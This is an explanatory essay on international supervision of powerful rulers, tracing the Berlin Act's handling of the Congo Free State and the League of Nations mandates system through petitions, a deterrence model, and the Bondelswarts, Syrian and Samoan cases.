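# International supervision of a powerful party that governs a weaker one

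## Why a ruler needs an outside supervisor, and why supervision is hard

International supervision of a ruler involves three parties. The *ruler* is a strong party that governs a weaker one or decides for it. The *governed people* are the weaker party, whose interests the arrangement exists to protect. The *supervisor* is an outside body that examines how the ruler treats them. The League of Nations built the first full system of this kind after the First World War, when Article 22 of its Covenant placed former German and Ottoman territories under states that had to answer to the League. The United Nations ran a successor system after 1945, and later arrangements in Kosovo, Iraq and Gaza share parts of the design. Some writers now want an international body to watch the companies that train the most capable AI models. In that case, the weaker party is the public, or the states without such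 AI.

An ordinary colony had only two parties, the territory and its ruler. *Colonies and Mandates* (Lesaffer, Kolb and Milanov, 2025) describes it as a territory under the total control of a foreign power. It includes the "triangular relationship" between the League, the territory and the governing state among the features that distinguished the League's system.

A ruler needs an outside supervisor because the people it governs cannot hold it to account themselves. Holding someone to account is usually taken to require the power to punish them when they fail in a duty without excuse. A population without votes or arms cannot punish its government. *Accountability in an unequal world* concludes more generally that the less powerful cannot, in this sense, hold the more powerful to account. It proposes "surrogate accountability" as a second-best, in which a third party acts in place of the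 less powerful.

According to *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, an outside supervisor needs information about what the power-holder does and the ability to impose sanctions. Grant (2004), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, adds that the power-holder must first have obligations, with accepted standards for measuring its conduct. Getting information from a ruler is harder than getting a promise of good conduct, because the ruler's own officials compile the statistics, keep the court records and control the roads.

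### The Congo Free State

Leopold II, king of the Belgians, ruled the Congo Free State from 1885 as his personal possession, separate from Belgium. That year, fourteen governments signed the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa*, which set rules for trade, navigation and the taking of territory. Article 6 bound every power with sovereignty or influence in the Congo basin to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", to care for their moral and material well-being, and to help suppress slavery.

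The Act provided for an international commission, but mainly to manage river matters such as pilot fees, quarantine and keeping the channel open. Article 8 let the commission supervise the Act's wider principles only where no power exercised sovereignty or a protectorate, so it could not supervise any ruler's compliance with them. Governments in dispute could agree to ask it to examine the facts. The complaints procedure covered only abuses by the commission's own staff, and complainants had to go through their country's consul. Congolese villagers had no consul, so they could not use it.

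Even this body, which needed five signatories to appoint delegates, still did not exist eighteen years later. In June 1903 a member of Parliament asked whether Britain would raise the matter. Lord Cranborne, the Foreign Office under-secretary, replied that there seemed no good reason to, since the government had received no complaints about navigation (Hansard, 1903). Two months later the same government sent the other signatories a dispatch about the treatment of the Congo's inhabitants. The Act provided no separate body to receive complaints on that subject. Forji Amin (2026), in *From Colonizers to Guardians*, observes that the Act left enforcement mainly to the colonising powers themselves.

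Outsiders learned what they did through private effort or by accident. In January 1903 Lord Cromer, who ran Egypt for Britain, travelled up the Nile along a stretch where the river divided British-ruled land from Leopold's. He saw many villages on the British bank and the islands, but none on the other side. He concluded that the people had fled because soldiers were free to plunder and rarely paid for supplies, though he had this second-hand and admitted that his visit was hurried. His letter opens *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma*, the volume in which Britain published the findings of its consul in the Congo, Casement (1904). Missionaries, to whom Article 6 promised special protection, had also been sending accounts home. Casement travelled through the interior in 1903, and Hansard (1904) records that the government laid his report before the Commons on 11 February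 1904. That year Casement and the campaigner E. D. Morel founded the Congo Reform Association. According to the Zinn Education Project's *This Day in History*, its members wrote articles and gave lectures that grew into a movement on both sides of the Atlantic.

The Congo government had already answered the British dispatch in a note of September 1903, printed in the same volume. It disputed almost everything a supervisor would have had to settle. On jurisdiction, it argued that nothing in the Berlin Act gave one signatory a right to intervene in another's internal administration, and that arbitration at The Hague could not cover questions of sovereignty. On standards, it described forced labour as a tax in kind of no more than forty hours a month, comparable to the hut taxes of British colonies. On evidence, it pointed out that the British relied on phrases like "it is reported" and admitted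 they did not know how far the accusations were true.

One exchange shows the difficulty. Critics claimed that a train had carried three carriages of slaves, a dozen of them in chains. The governor-general replied that most were army recruits and that the men in chains were convicts, and he gave their numbers in the prison register at Boma. He may have been right, but the register belonged to the accused administration, and no outside body had the right to inspect it.

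The note also questioned the critics' motives, arguing that they wanted to partition the Congo and had begun their campaign only once it became profitable. It cited a rise in exports from 10 million in 1895 to 50 million in 1902, which also indicates how much the ruler stood to lose by changing its methods. Belgium took over the territory from Leopold in 1908, twenty-three years after the Act.

### Patrols and alarms

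*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a study of how the United States Congress oversees federal agencies, is the source of the usual terms for how an overseer finds out about problems. In "police patrol" oversight, the overseer looks for violations on its own initiative by examining a sample of an agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures through which citizens and interest groups can complain, and acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress seldom patrols because it rationally prefers alarms, not because it neglects its duty, as other scholars had concluded. Laws often state their goals so vaguely that an overseer on patrol may not recognise a violation, whereas a complaint identifies the person harmed.

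In a territory ruled from overseas, an inspector's tour is a patrol, and a village chief's letter of complaint is an alarm. The argument for alarms applies only partly here. An American trade association that dislikes a regulation has lawyers, a congressman and little fear of reprisal. But a governed people may have nobody to write to or share no language with the reader, and the official they complain about may run the post office that handles their letters.

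Supervision is also hard because people who raise an alarm have a stake in the outcome, so their reports are not necessarily credible. Bawn (1994) discusses this weakness in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, a comment on a formal model of fire alarms. A report can be credible if its source must give something up to complain, would damage their reputation by lying, or is known to want what the overseer wants. The model contrasts organised interests, which understand an agency's decisions without extra effort and have a reputation to protect, with unorganised ones, which must spend effort to find out what a decision means and have no reputation at stake.

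Outsiders have seen most governed populations as the second kind, however much those populations knew about their own treatment. Missionary societies and consuls belong to the first kind, which may help explain why Europe listened to them about the Congo. The Congo government seems to have understood this, because it dismissed one hostile witness as a former employee, "declared unfit for service", whose offer to write favourable press articles it had turned down.

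Scholars disagree about how far any of this restrains an expert body. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe one camp that assumes officials will systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegation amounts to abdication, and another that sees a great deal of oversight and assumes it is enough. Bawn's comment suggests that neither assumption is safe, because what the overseer learns depends on institutional details, such as how hard it is to report a problem, and the overseer can change some of them. Congress can make access easier for the groups it wants to help. A supervisor of colonial rule could in principle do the same by accepting letters directly or by going to the territory to hear complaints.

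### When exposure deters

Exposure helps the governed people only if it changes what the ruler does. It can do so in advance: Grant notes that the powerful may hold back from abuse because they anticipate sanctions. A simple condition, familiar from the economics of crime, states when they will. Let *g* be what a breach is worth to the ruler. Let *p* be the chance that the breach comes to light, and *L* the loss that follows if it does, including any gain the ruler then has to give up. A ruler that goes by expected values holds back only if

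p × L > g

The two factors on the left correspond to the two requirements above, information and sanctions. Because they are multiplied together, having plenty of one cannot make up for having none of the other.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler gains 10 from a breach and loses 40 if the breach is exposed. To deter the ruler, the chance of exposure, p, must exceed 10/40, or 0.25. Suppose also that the supervisor has three channels. The ruler's own annual report has a 0.05 chance of revealing the breach, letters of complaint have a 0.20 chance, and a visit by inspectors has a 0.10 chance. No single channel reaches 0.25. But if the channels are independent, the chance that all three miss the breach is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.684, so the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.684 = 0.316, which exceeds 0.25.

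| Channels at work | p | Expected loss (p × 40) | Deters a breach worth 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler's report alone | 0.05 | 2.0 | No |
| Complaints alone | 0.20 | 8.0 | No |
| Inspection alone | 0.10 | 4.0 | No |
| Report and complaints | 0.24 | 9.6 | No |
| Complaints and inspection | 0.28 | 11.2 | Yes |
| All three, independent | 0.316 | 12.6 | Yes |
| All three, under the ruler's control | 0.05 | 2.0 | No |

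In this example, the supervisor could do without the ruler's own report, but deterrence would fail without either of the other two channels. If the breach becomes worth 13 instead of 10, even all three channels are not enough, which is a reason to worry about any ruler whose profits are climbing as they did in the Congo.

The last row holds only if the three channels are independent, meaning that whatever blocks one leaves the others working. If the ruler writes the report, opens the mail, and chooses the inspectors' route and interpreter, the three channels work more like one, and p can fall back to 0.05. L would then have to exceed 200 to deter the same breach. If nothing happens to a ruler after a bad finding, L is zero, and no amount of information will deter a breach.

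The loss L need not be a formal penalty. Leopold never faced a court, but he eventually lost the territory after years of public campaigning. By then he had collected two decades of revenue, and a ruler gives less weight to a loss that distant than to one due next year. The condition also assumes that the ruler weighs gains against losses and controls its own people. A soldier who plunders a village on his own account does not bear the state's loss, and the state can treat his case as ordinary crime. The Congo government did this when it cited its courts' convictions as proof that it was fulfilling its mission.

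### The supervisor's own incentives

A supervisor can let p and L fall even if the ruler does not interfere. Much depends on who appoints it, who pays it and who is free to ignore it. The Berlin Act declared its river commission independent of the local authorities on the Congo, but not of the governments in Europe. Each government was to choose its own delegate and pay him directly. The commission's regulations needed the approval of the powers represented on it. It could call on their warships, but each captain still had to follow any instructions from his own government.

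Those governments had little reason to press hard. When several states share oversight, each is tempted to leave it to the rest, because a state that complains has to face the quarrel, while the people who benefit cannot vote in its elections. Legislatures with far better resources also neglect routine monitoring. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* reports Elaine Kamarck's finding that the US Congress still reacts to scandals but has become less willing to monitor agencies in advance.

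States that rule others have another reason for caution. The Congo government ended its note by citing its accuser's own colonial record: insurrections in Sierra Leone, a costly war in Somaliland, and a single military action in Nigeria that, according to English newspapers, had killed 700 people. A supervisor made up of colonial powers would know that any standard it set for one of them might apply to the others.

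Even a diligent outsider may want something other than what the governed people want. Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald (2013) studied private schemes for labour standards in developing countries, where consumers and activists hold decision-makers to account on behalf of workers. They call this "proxy accountability" and try to explain why the intended beneficiaries sometimes do not welcome the results. British complaints about the Congo similarly concerned trade monopolies as well as cruelty. An international organisation that itself governs also needs outside scrutiny. The article *Guarding the guards* examines how third parties can set standards for such organisations, review their conduct and impose sanctions.

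Six questions make it possible to compare one arrangement with another:

1. Why did the ruler accept supervision? A ruler that agreed as a favour can threaten to withdraw.
2. What did it have to report, and who drafted the questions?
3. What could the supervisor find out for itself, without the ruler's help or permission?
4. How could the governed people complain, and did their complaints pass through the ruler's hands?
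5. What followed a bad finding?
6. How did the arrangement end, and who had the power to end it?

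## How the League of Nations examined colonial rulers

The Covenant of the League of Nations went further than the Berlin Act by requiring each ruler of a former German or Ottoman territory to report every year and by creating a permanent commission to examine the reports. The League's *The Mandates System* (1945) explains in detail how this worked. It is well documented, but its author, P. M. Anker, was describing the work of his own office, the League's Mandates Section. He wrote it while governments were preparing to discuss a successor system.

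### The bargain of 1919

Allied armies had occupied Germany's colonies and the Arab parts of the Ottoman Empire during the war. Several governments wanted to annex what they held, especially in the Pacific, and cited their wartime sacrifices, their security or the welfare of the inhabitants. But the leaders of the Russian Revolution had called for a peace without annexations, and Allied statesmen had made similar declarations. In December 1917 the British Labour Party proposed handing all the colonies of tropical Africa to a future League, which would govern them as a single state with its own staff.

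In December 1918 Jan Smuts, a South African general, proposed a middle course in which the League would hold final authority over a territory but one state would govern it on the League's behalf. Smuts rejected direct international government because, he said, officials from different nations did not work loyally together, and the result was "paralysis tempered by intrigue". Under his plan the League would issue a charter for each territory and keep full power to supervise how it was governed. The inhabitants could appeal to the League against any gross breach of the charter. Smuts meant the plan for Eastern Europe and the Near East. He left out the German colonies, whose people he called barbarians unable to govern themselves. His own government wanted to annex one of those colonies, South West Africa.

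The American president, Woodrow Wilson, took up the plan and extended it to the German colonies. In January 1919 the leading Allied governments agreed on a text that, after some changes, became Article 22 of the Covenant. The final version kept the charters and added the commission, but did not include the inhabitants' right of appeal.

Britain and France accepted supervision because outright annexation had become hard to defend. The Toynbee Prize Foundation's *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015), an interview with the historian Susan Pedersen, attributes this change to Wilson's talk of self-determination and the Bolsheviks' attacks on a capitalist war. The rulers also kept control of the terms. The Allied powers, not the League, decided who would govern each territory and drafted the charters, which the League Council adopted with slight amendments. Britain, France and Japan, which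 all governed mandates, had permanent seats on the Council, the League's executive body.

### What each class of mandate required

Article 22 of the League's Covenant described the well-being and development of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" as "a sacred trust of civilisation". The legal model was the guardianship of a minor, in which the guardian must use their authority for the ward's benefit, may not profit from it, and gives up the role once the ward can manage alone. Article 22 set no date for ending the guardianship and no penalty for a guardian who failed. It divided the territories into three classes, according to how developed the drafters considered their peoples to be.

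| Class | Territories and rulers | The ruler's role |
|---|---|---|
| A | Syria and Lebanon (France); Palestine and Transjordan, Iraq (Britain) | Advise and assist a provisionally independent nation until it can stand alone |
| B | Cameroons and Togoland (each divided between France and Britain); Tanganyika (Britain); Ruanda-Urundi (Belgium) | Govern directly, under detailed conditions |
| C | South West Africa (South Africa); Western Samoa (New Zealand); New Guinea (Australia); Nauru (British Empire, run by Australia); islands north of the equator (Japan) | Govern under its own laws, as part of its own territory, with safeguards for the inhabitants |

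The B and C charters obliged the ruler to promote the inhabitants' well-being "to the utmost". It had to suppress the slave trade, and it could use forced labour only for essential public works and for adequate pay. It could give the inhabitants military training only for police work and local defence, though France could use troops from its B mandates elsewhere in a general war. In a B mandate, the ruler also had to respect local land law, and any transfer of land to an outsider needed its approval.

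The A charters contained no general welfare clause, on the theory that the inhabitants would look after their own welfare with the ruler's advice. The ruler still controlled foreign relations. In Palestine, Britain had to bring about a Jewish national home and also safeguard the civil and religious rights of all inhabitants. Iraq had no charter, because Britain put its obligations into treaties with the Iraqi king.

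The B charters, and the A charters in similar form, guaranteed citizens of every League member equal treatment in trade. This gave other governments a commercial reason to check on the ruler. In 1931, for example, the German member of the Commission objected to a contract that exempted French mail ships from port dues in the French Cameroons (Bentwich 1934, *The development of the "B" and "C" mandates*). Foreign governments had no comparable stake in how much a ruler paid its road workers.

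### The Commission and its staff

The Permanent Mandates Commission first met in October 1921, with nine members. The Council chose them for their personal competence, and none could hold a post that made them directly dependent on their government. Retired officials could serve, and five of the first nine members had been colonial governors, ministers or high officials. Lord Lugard, the British member for thirteen years, had governed Nigeria.

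The Commission's constitution also required a majority from states without mandates. Four members came from states that held mandates (Britain, France, Belgium and Japan), and five came from states that did not (Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Portugal and Sweden). But of those five states, only Sweden had no colonies. A Portuguese member who set a strict standard for Belgium in Ruanda-Urundi might later see critics apply it to Portuguese rule in Angola. In *Supervising Imperialism*, a study of petitions from the African mandates, Hibbeln concludes that close agreement between the members and the ruling powers about colonial rule hindered supervision.

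The members did have some reasons to act independently. They had no fixed terms, several stayed for more than a decade, and their questions appeared in print under their own names. The Council also added a Swiss professor, William Rappard, in December 1924, and made room for a German in 1927. Germany had lost these colonies and had good reason to notice faults in how others ran them.

Rappard was the first director of the Mandates Section, the small Geneva office that served the Commission. The office collected parliamentary debates, scientific studies and press articles about the territories and passed them to the members, which gave the Commission information that the ruler had not written. Because the office served the League's governments, Rappard could hardly have claimed more for this material than he did. He told the members in 1922 that his staff judged only whether an author seemed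 sincere, serious and competent, and that such documents could never be the sole basis for any action.

### One yearly cycle

In August 1920 the Council decided that the League would examine whether a ruler had stayed within its legal powers and whether it had used them well. It could have limited the Commission's inquiry to the first question. The Belgian representative who proposed the broader inquiry also advised "extreme prudence", so as not to give the rulers grounds for complaint.

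Each cycle began with a questionnaire that the Commission had drafted for that class of mandate, and the ruler was supposed to arrange its annual report to match. France did not do so at first for Syria, but it promised to follow the questionnaire the next year, according to the Commission's observations (League of Nations, 1924). Rulers also had to attach the full text of the laws and general administrative decisions they had made for the territory.

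The Commission then questioned the accredited representative, the official whom the ruler sent to answer for its report. Rulers at first sent officials from their capitals, but in 1924 the Commission asked for the people who ran the territories, and the Council supported the request. The League's *Minutes of the Ninth Session* (1926) show that Colonel Symes, chief secretary of the Palestine administration, attended on 22 June 1926. The chairman suggested discussing the annual report together with four petitions. An official like Symes knew far more than one from London, though he was also defending his own work.

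The League questioned colonial rulers subject by subject. The contents list of its minutes on New Guinea (League of Nations, 1932) includes disputed land claims, agricultural officers' salaries, labour, schools, alcohol, public health and the official anthropologist's reports.

After the representative left the room, the members drafted their observations. The representative could attach comments, and the whole file went to the Council. The Commission could not give a ruler orders or address recommendations to it directly, but the Council usually agreed with the Commission and asked the ruler to do what the Commission had requested. The League published the ruler's report, the minutes, the observations and the representative's comments. The minutes of the 37 sessions fill about 8,000 pages, and the rulers sent them to their officials in the territories. Every year a delegation in the League's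 Assembly, usually Norway's, also had the mandates referred to a committee for debate.

A dispute over Tanganyika in 1932 shows the whole cycle. White settlers, who were powerful in neighbouring Kenya, hoped to unite British East Africa into a self-governing dominion. An official British commission had recommended a federal union that included Tanganyika. A British parliamentary committee then heard African witnesses from Tanganyika and Uganda, who did not want closer ties with Kenya, and advised against any far-reaching step for the time being. In September 1932 Britain sent the League's Commission the documents, with a letter repeating the committee's view that the time was "not yet ripe" for union.

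The words "not yet" worried some members. Bentwich recounts that they feared Britain would reach the same result through small administrative measures, and that Rappard compared the situation to being invited to slide down a slope by imperceptible degrees. Members questioned Lord Plymouth, a junior minister, about the governors' conference, the customs union and a new postal union. In their mild observations, they hoped to receive a report on railway rates, noted a promise of more information about the post, and asked for evidence that the customs union did not harm Tanganyika. In January 1933 the German member of the Council attacked the idea of union, and the British member replied that his government would keep the Commission informed at every stage.

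The Commission had obtained a public promise because it noticed two words in a letter. It had not stopped the union. Parliament's committee had already advised against the union, and the governors of the territories agreed.

Anker lists cases where the Commission's observations did lead to changes:

- In 1922 it objected that the border between Tanganyika and Ruanda-Urundi harmed the local population. Britain and Belgium moved the border the following year.
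- In 1924 it asked for more spending on public health in Tanganyika, and by 1927 the budget had grown considerably.
- In 1929 it noted that Nauru had acted on its suggestions about the treatment of Chinese labourers.
- In 1934 it warned that a decree in French Togoland and the French Cameroons might break the equal-trade rule. France had repealed the decree by the next year.

He writes that he could have given many more examples. In these cases the supervisor's polite pressure was enough, but none of them required a ruler to give up power to the people it governed.

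A ruler that ignored the Council faced little beyond bad publicity. If negotiation failed, another League member could take the ruler to the Permanent Court of International Justice over the meaning of the mandate, but the governed people could not.

### Petitions through the ruler's hands

People in the mandates started writing to the League almost as soon as the war ended, although the Covenant gave them no right to do so. On 31 January 1923, the Council created a right of petition, which was a right to submit written complaints or requests. The rules followed a British proposal from the previous year.

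Inhabitants had to send petitions through the government that ruled them, which had six months to forward them to Geneva with its comments. If an inhabitant wrote to Geneva directly, the Commission returned the letter with instructions to send it through that government. Outsiders, such as a humanitarian society in London, could write to the Commission's chairman, who rejected anything obviously trivial and asked the ruling government to comment on the rest.

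The Commission then decided whether each petition was "receivable", meaning fit to consider. It rejected petitions that were anonymous, that repeated a recent complaint without important new information, or that concerned a matter for the courts. It also rejected any complaint incompatible with the Covenant or the mandate, which ruled out requests to end the mandate. The ban on anonymous petitions was especially hard on inhabitants, because they had to send their petitions through the ruler and so had to give their names to the government they were accusing.

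The League of Nations study defends these rules as a way to discourage slander and protect the ruler's authority. The six months could also help petitioners, since Hibbeln finds that local governments usually settled smaller complaints, such as those about land use, before the Commission discussed them. But the Commission also learned less as a result. Complaints were no longer a channel independent of the ruler, in the sense used in the earlier deterrence example.

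According to Hibbeln, there were more than fifty petitions about the B mandates between 1920 and 1939. Few arrived before 1925, and the number peaked in the 1930s, mainly because earlier petitioners wrote again. Many more came from the French territories than from the British ones. Literate communities and chiefs sent most of the petitions. The total is small for territories with millions of inhabitants; Tanganyika alone had about five million. Petitioning was more common elsewhere, and the Toynbee Prize Foundation refers to thousands of petitioners, from Samoa to Palestine.

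The Duala, a trading people on the coast of the French Cameroons, were the most persistent petitioners in the B mandates. They wanted back land that Germany had expropriated and France had kept. None of the petitions from the French Cameroons reached the Council, and several took a long time to reach even the Commission.

| Petition from the French Cameroons | Date on petition | France forwarded it | Interval |
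|---|---|---|---|
| Duala chiefs, on land | 11 August 1929 | 5 June 1931 | Almost 22 months |
| Chief Manga Bell | 5 September 1930 | 5 June 1931 | 9 months |
| On the shooting of women protesters | 5 August 1931 | 2 February 1932 | 6 months |
| Vincent Ganty, with a memorandum by Duala notables | 21 August 1931 | 13 March 1933 | Almost 19 months |
| Union Camerounaise, asking for A status | 9 May 1938 | 27 July 1938 | Under 3 months |

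A petition may have reached the French authorities some time after the date written on it, but that is unlikely to explain a delay of a year or more.

In December 1929 about fifty Duala signed a seventeen-page petition, with dozens of pages of supporting material, asking the League to end the mandate and declare the Cameroons a neutral, independent country. According to Hibbeln, the French commissioner attributed the petition to a German agent, claiming that the Duala had neither the industry nor the intelligence to produce it. France disputed the petitioners' right to make such a request and told the Commission that they "indicate nothing specific" and that their petition hardly deserved an answer. Leopoldo Palacios, the Commission's Spanish member, reported on the petition and found most of it non-receivable because it called for remodelling the territory's whole system of government.

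The petition about the shooting claimed that police had fired on women during mass protests and gravely wounded many of them. According to the French, a gendarme's shotgun had gone off by accident during a protest against a new poll tax and hit nine women, only one of them seriously. The gendarme received a reprimand. The Commission could not question the women, the gendarme or a doctor, so it could not determine for itself which account was right.

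Outsiders with better access were no more successful. M. J. Fortie, an American writer who had once owned a rubber plantation in Tanganyika, revisited the territory in 1933 and later sent three petitions. He argued that Britain was using taxes to force Africans to work for white employers, against the spirit of the mandate's ban on forced labour. He also asked the Commission to station an observer there from a country without colonies. Britain answered almost line by line and attached two annexes about Fortie's activities. The Dutch member who reported on the case expected the Commission to accept the British answer because of Britain's "admirable annual report" and its representative's testimony. The Commission rejected the petitions, relying on evidence from the government Fortie was complaining about.

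### Visits and hearings

Others had suggested inspection before Fortie. In 1920 Haiti's delegate to the League Assembly proposed that every ruler send a yearly mission, made up of members of its own parliament if possible, to question the inhabitants of its mandate. The League did not adopt the idea.

The Commission debated visits in 1925, after a petition from the Palestine Arab Congress. Palacios found the official explanations inadequate and proposed a visit to Palestine. The Italian chairman supported visits in principle. The Dutch vice-chairman thought visits would improve the system in theory, but doubted that any ruler would submit to an inquiry that would eventually cover its whole policy. Rappard said his trip to Palestine had entirely changed his view of the country, yet he opposed a formal proposal because it would cause "an explosion of feeling". Lugard called the idea quite impracticable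 because it would put the ruler in the position of a defendant.

The Commission reached no decision. It told the Council that it doubted it could make an adequate recommendation on so complex a subject from written documents, even with the ruler's representative there to explain them. The Council asked it to give its best judgment on the information it had.

Governments sometimes accepted investigators despite concerns about prestige. The Council sent special commissions to the Iraqi–Turkish frontier in 1924, to the Wailing Wall in Jerusalem in 1930, and to the Syrian–Iraqi frontier in 1931. Most of its missions dealt with disputes, often over borders, that the parties themselves had brought to the Council. Governments accepted investigators to help settle such disputes, but not to examine inhabitants' complaints about their ruler.

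The Commission then raised a less intrusive option, hearing petitioners in person. In June 1926 it reported that it could not always tell whether a petition was well founded, and that in such cases a hearing might be "indispensable". It made no firm recommendation and asked for the Council's views. The Council consulted the ruling powers, and all of them opposed hearings. They also objected to a longer questionnaire that the Commission had proposed that year.

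The ruling governments argued that a hearing would set petitioner and ruler against each other and turn the Commission into a court, which was contrary to the nature of the system. They said it would also weaken the ruler's authority and help people who wanted disorder more than reform. They added that petitioners at home did not usually have a right to a hearing either. This comparison was weak, because a British or French petitioner could also vote. The objection to becoming a court was stronger, since the Commission described its task as both supervising the rulers and cooperating with them, but it was already hearing the rulers' side in person.

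On 7 March 1927 the Council decided that there was "no occasion to modify the procedure", but its rapporteur left open an exceptional procedure for cases where the usual means could not produce the necessary information. The Commission never officially heard a petitioner, as judges later noted in the International Court of Justice's *Admissibility of Hearings by the Committee on South West Africa* (1956). Members could still meet petitioners privately. But according to a UN committee report summarised in the Court's *Statement of the United States of America*, they could make no official use of what they heard unless someone formally submitted it in writing. Inhabitants of a mandate had to send such submissions through the ruler.

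## How the League's supervision worked under strain: three revolts and the release of Iraq

The Permanent Mandates Commission relied on rulers for its information, and this mattered more when it had to judge killings than when it reviewed railway rates. In South West Africa, Syria and Western Samoa, the ruler used force against people who resisted it, and the Commission had to judge events it could not investigate. In Iraq, Britain wanted to give up its mandate, and the Commission had to advise on whether the country was ready for independence.

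### The Bondelswarts, 1922

The Bondelswarts were a community of herders near the southern border of South West Africa, the former German colony that South Africa governed. They had long resented a dog tax, cattle-branding rules and the loss of land. In April 1922 Abraham Morris, who had led guerrillas against the Germans, returned from exile, and a group of Bondelswarts stopped the police from arresting him. Gysbert Hofmeyr, the territory's administrator, appointed himself commander-in-chief and sent about 400 men against them. Smuts, now South Africa's prime minister, sent two aircraft, which bombed the village of Guruchas on 29 May, according to the Daily Maverick, a South African newspaper. *High Treason* (Gordon 2022), a study of the official inquiries, puts the dead at more than 115 men, women and children. The government's forces lost two men.

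In July a member of the British Parliament asked about reports that one aircraft had dropped 40 bombs and fired 2,000 rounds at a party of 500 people. Winston Churchill, the colonial secretary, replied that South Africa held the mandate (Hansard, 1922). In September South Africa's delegate, Sir Edgar Walton, gave the League Assembly a report by Hofmeyr himself and promised a full and impartial inquiry. The Assembly expected the Commission to take up the case at its next session.

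Smuts gave the inquiry to the three members of South Africa's Native Affairs Commission. Two of them criticised the administration and found many Bondelswarts living at the "extreme edge of destitution". The third, a general and member of parliament, blamed the character of the Bondelswarts. The Waikato Times reported in *African Native Revolt* (1923) that the inquiry also thought the government should have called on the Bondelswarts to surrender before bombing them. Smuts forwarded the findings to Geneva without endorsing them. He also sent Major Herbst, the territory's secretary, who had been deeply involved in suppressing the revolt. Herbst told the Mandates Commission that his own government's inquiry was biased and unreliable, and he avoided questions such as who had fired first.

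All the documents before the Commission came from South Africa. In May and June 1923, a court in the territory had tried the Bondelswarts' chief, Jacobus Christian, for high treason and heard sworn testimony. Gordon finds that the League's debates ignored this trial, although it took place before Herbst went to Geneva.

South Africa could edit the record of its own evidence. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Third Session* (1923) show that Walton and Herbst had corrected their recorded statements, so that the statements no longer quite matched the Commission's draft report. The members agreed that such corrections were normal as long as they did not completely alter the text. They then softened their draft, changing "asserting" to "giving to understand" where it described Herbst's claim that the inquiry was badly conducted.

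The members disagreed about how far they could judge the case. Freire d'Andrade of Portugal objected that the draft called the evidence incomplete and passed judgment anyway. He considered the charge of excessive severity "not proved". Pierre Orts of Belgium answered that the evidence was enough for a judgment with reservations. Lugard opposed a sentence describing the affair as the kind of incident that occurred in every African colony, because it accused every nation with colonies there.

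The Italian chairman, the Marquis Theodoli, wanted the report to say that the interests of the inhabitants came before those of the whites. Orts replied that neither the Covenant nor the mandate contained such a rule, and that South Africa could fairly ask where the Commission had found it. Theodoli submitted a separate opinion and withdrew from the rest of the session. He wrote that the administration had pursued "a policy of force rather than of persuasion", in the interests of the colonists.

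The final report was still severe. It identified three immediate causes:

- The dog tax had led to 140 prosecutions and more than 100 penalties.
- A vagrancy law allowed the arrest of any African without visible means of support, which the law set at ten cattle or fifty smaller animals.
- Whites could keep their own branding irons, but Africans had to get theirs from the administration.

The Commission concluded that Hofmeyr had exaggerated the danger, that he could have prevented the rebellion by acting earlier, and that the repression was too severe. It also criticised him for commanding the troops himself, because this left the inhabitants with no impartial authority to appeal to.

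After reading a draft of the report, Herbst asked for another hearing. He argued that severe criticism would destroy the administrator's standing and make governing almost impossible. Walton added that the report would only make Africans "more difficult to manage". The Council's resolution was milder than the Commission's report. It attributed the trouble to unstable conditions after harsh German rule and a war between whites, and it deplored a lack of understanding "on both sides".

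South Africa did little in response. Herbst had already rejected transferring the officials involved. When Denys Reitz, a friend of Smuts, visited the area in 1925, he found it hard to see how anyone could live on such barren land. The Nation's *Imperialism With an Internationalist Face*, a review of Susan Pedersen's history of the mandates, concludes that the criticism had little effect in the territory. Pedersen, whom Gordon quotes, thinks the affair damaged South Africa's reputation and forced the Commission to work out its own doctrine.

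### Damascus, 1925 and 1926

In Syria the Commission had more information from outsiders. In the summer of 1925, the Druze leader Sultan al-Atrash began a revolt against French rule that spread across Syria and Lebanon. Rebels entered Damascus in October, and the French army bombarded the city. A correspondent of *The Times* and a missionary who had witnessed the bombardment published accounts. According to *Syrian Mandate*, a newspaper report from that November, the high commissioner, General Sarrail, told French parliamentarians that "a few shells" had ended the revolt, but the fighting continued into the following year.

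France's annual report covered only the calmer period before the revolt. The Commission refused to accept it and demanded an account of the disturbances. It postponed the question to a special session and told the French representative that it was following events with great anxiety, as the Swedish member of the Council recounted in the League of Nations' *Permanent Mandates Commission* (1925).

The session ran in Rome from 16 February to 6 March 1926. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that the Commission had a French memorandum and a petition in which the Syro-Palestinian Congress, an Arab nationalist group, demanded that France give up the mandate. The American lawyer Quincy Wright also thought that France should lose it. According to Pedersen's chapter *The return of ‘civilization’*, members sharply questioned Robert de Caix, who had designed much of French policy in Syria.

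The Commission's report criticised the earlier French administration, especially its lack of continuity. Syria had had five high commissioners between 1919 and 1925, not counting acting ones (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Report of Permanent Mandates Commission on Syrian Situation Published*, 1926). This criticism was safe for the Commission to make because it concerned how France had organised its rule, not whether France should rule Syria. France had also replaced Sarrail before the session, after severe criticism in its own press. The Council accepted a British proposal to postpone its reply to the petition (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *League Council Postpones Reply to Petition of Syrio-palestine Congress*, 1926).

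On 7 May, about two months after the Rome session, French forces bombarded Damascus again. Sarrail's successor, Henri de Jouvenel, later appeared before the Commission. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that members challenged him over the attack, which had allegedly killed 600 people and destroyed 1,000 buildings. They also accused him of demanding unconditional surrender in defiance of the Council's instructions, and his administration of censoring the Rome report.

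If that last charge was true, the people the report was about could not freely read it. Publicity in Europe might still have restrained France, but the second bombardment suggests that it did not that spring. Pedersen concludes that the League upheld the French in the end. In September 1926 the Council heard sharp criticism of the Commission for its use of petitions, particularly in the Syrian case.

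### The Mau in Western Samoa

The Mau was a mass movement against New Zealand's rule in Western Samoa. Its followers resisted mainly by peaceful means, such as refusing to pay taxes. According to The Nation, about 8,000 of an estimated 8,500 adult Samoan men signed a petition asking the League for freedom from New Zealand.

The petition should have been a credible warning, since its signatories were complaining by name about the government that ruled them. But the Commission dismissed it because its rules barred petitions that asked for an end to a mandate. The Nation calls the result a "miserable legitimation of repression".

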